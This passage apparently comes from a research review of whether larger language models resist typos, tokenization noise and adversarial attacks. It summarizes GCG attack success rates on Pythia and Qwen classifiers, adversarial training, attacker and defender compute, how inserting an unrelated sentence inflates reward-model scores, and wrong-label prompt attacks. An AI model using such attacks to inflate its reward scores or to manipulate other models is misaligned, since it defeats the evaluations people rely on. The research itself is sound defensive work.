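Typos usually reduce the performance of larger models less. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that a 10% typo rate caused a relative loss of 9.9% in the smallest Gemma models and 3.7% in the largest. Zhu and colleagues found that swapping letters lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's score on school maths by 13 points and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's by 28.

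Within the Tev1 family, typos changed 16.0% of answers at 0.8 billion parameters and 8.0% at 4 billion. Across the full table, robustness does not improve steadily with size, although Delaunay says it does. Laya, the smallest model, did slightly better than the larger Tev1, while Clef-Flash, with more than twice as many parameters as the larger Tev1, did worse. Training and the form of the answer matter too. The larger Tev1 is built on Qwen3.5-4B. Typos changed 10.7% of Qwen3.5-4B's own answers when Delaunay asked for one token, and 14.9% when he asked for structured output with reasons.

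Kodavali and Singh found no clear correlation between size and robustness to noise in the models they tested. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult benchmark, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters stayed close to its original score even with typos in half the words. Its low starting score may partly explain this, as with other small models.

Larger models don't always handle uncertainty better on damaged text. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on French questions with apostrophes removed, accents removed or keyboard typos added. It measured accuracy and the average loss, which rises when a model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The table shows how much both measures changed at the higher of two error rates. At that rate, removing apostrophes altered about 5% of words, and each of the other errors altered about 10%.

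| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Increase in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.79 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.31 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.34 | 0.007 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.16 | 0.017 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.62 | 0.024 |

The largest Gemma model's accuracy fell less than half as much as the smallest model's, but its average loss rose more than three times as much. The larger rise in loss matters if a program uses the model's probabilities, for instance to send uncertain cases to a person.

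Accuracy and robustness can also improve separately. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested models on unchanged text split into unusual tokens. On maths problems in several languages, accuracy with normal tokens was 44% to 45% for every model size, while the relative loss from unusual tokens fell from 21.1% at 4 billion parameters to 16.2% at 14 billion. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted nouns from inference items and found higher accuracy with little gain in robustness. OLMo 3 32B scored ten points higher than OLMo 3 7B on the original ANLI items, but after the deletions it kept 19% of its above-chance performance, compared with 14% for the 7B model. On MNLI, the two models kept 70% and 68%.

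The kind of change also matters, as Otmakhova and colleagues found with spelling errors and negation. When they compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, nearly all the improvement came between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The 405-billion-parameter version did no better overall, although with about 100 items per change, a small gain could easily go undetected.

### Does a larger model resist attacks?

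The evidence for attacks is less consistent. Howe and colleagues ran the GCG attack against Pythia models with between 7.6 million and 12 billion parameters. On IMDB film reviews, the attack's success rate fell from almost 100% for the smallest model to under 20% for the largest. On spam detection, it was higher for a model with 6.7 billion parameters than for one with 124 million. On a word-length comparison task, size made no difference. Results for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters were also mixed.

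These differences are hard to predict from standard accuracy. Even the smallest Pythia model got at least 98% of the unaltered spam items right, so the larger ones had almost no room to do better.

Training on attacked examples improved robustness much more reliably than increasing model size did. Howe and colleagues repeatedly attacked each model, added the successful texts to its training data and trained it again. On several tasks, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and with more rounds it fell below 5% for models of all sizes. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total.

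Attackers can also use more computation. When the attacker and the defender both doubled their computation for a model of a given size, the attack succeeded more often. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders might eventually have the advantage. This is an extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters.

Some attacks work better on larger models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports that reward models did not become steadily more robust from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, and that inserting an unrelated sentence raised the score more often in the larger ones.

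*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) reports a more favourable trend for a different attack, which puts wrong labels on the examples in a prompt. Across 21 models, larger ones usually tolerated more wrong labels, although a 3-billion-parameter model did slightly better than one with 7 billion. Models with less than 70% accuracy on clean prompts tolerated almost none. Some of this pattern follows from how the test works, because a model that can't learn a task from correct examples has little performance to lose.

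### Is there a trade-off with accuracy?

Some researchers argue that making a model more robust must make it less accurate. One reason could be that a cue that an attacker can change can still be useful. If the word "superb" nearly always indicates a positive review, a model trained to ignore it because an attacker might replace it will misclassify some ordinary reviews. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also warn that training a model to ignore small differences may teach it to ignore ones that matter.

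The clearest evidence in text that greater robustness can lower standard accuracy comes from training meant to guarantee correct predictions under many word swaps. Jia and colleagues found that training on interval bounds made classifiers much harder to attack but lowered their standard accuracy by eight points. In the voting method of Ye and colleagues, longer word lists add randomness, and the longest lists lowered both standard accuracy and the share of reviews proved to be classified correctly.

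Training on attacked examples often lowers accuracy on unaltered text much less. Howe and colleagues found that this accuracy usually stayed the same or improved, but several of their tasks were easy and may not reveal a loss that would show up on harder ones. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' French experiments, training with guided edits barely lowered the score on unaltered text, while training with random edits lowered it more and also produced a less robust system.

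For models that score texts, such as search rankers and reward models, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* reports that several kinds of training on altered texts improved both robustness and ordinary performance. Combining methods worked better than using any one alone. The paper also notes that earlier attempts to train text-generating models against attacks often made them less useful on ordinary tasks.

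The trade-off therefore depends on the training method and the kind of model. It is well supported for small classifiers with guarantees over large sets of word swaps, and there is some evidence for it in models that generate text. It doesn't hold in general for classifiers and scoring models trained on attacked examples. Comparisons between existing models also don't show that accuracy itself makes them fragile. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was more accurate and more sensitive to typos than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but in Zhu and colleagues' tests, the least accurate models kept the smallest share of their above-chance performance.
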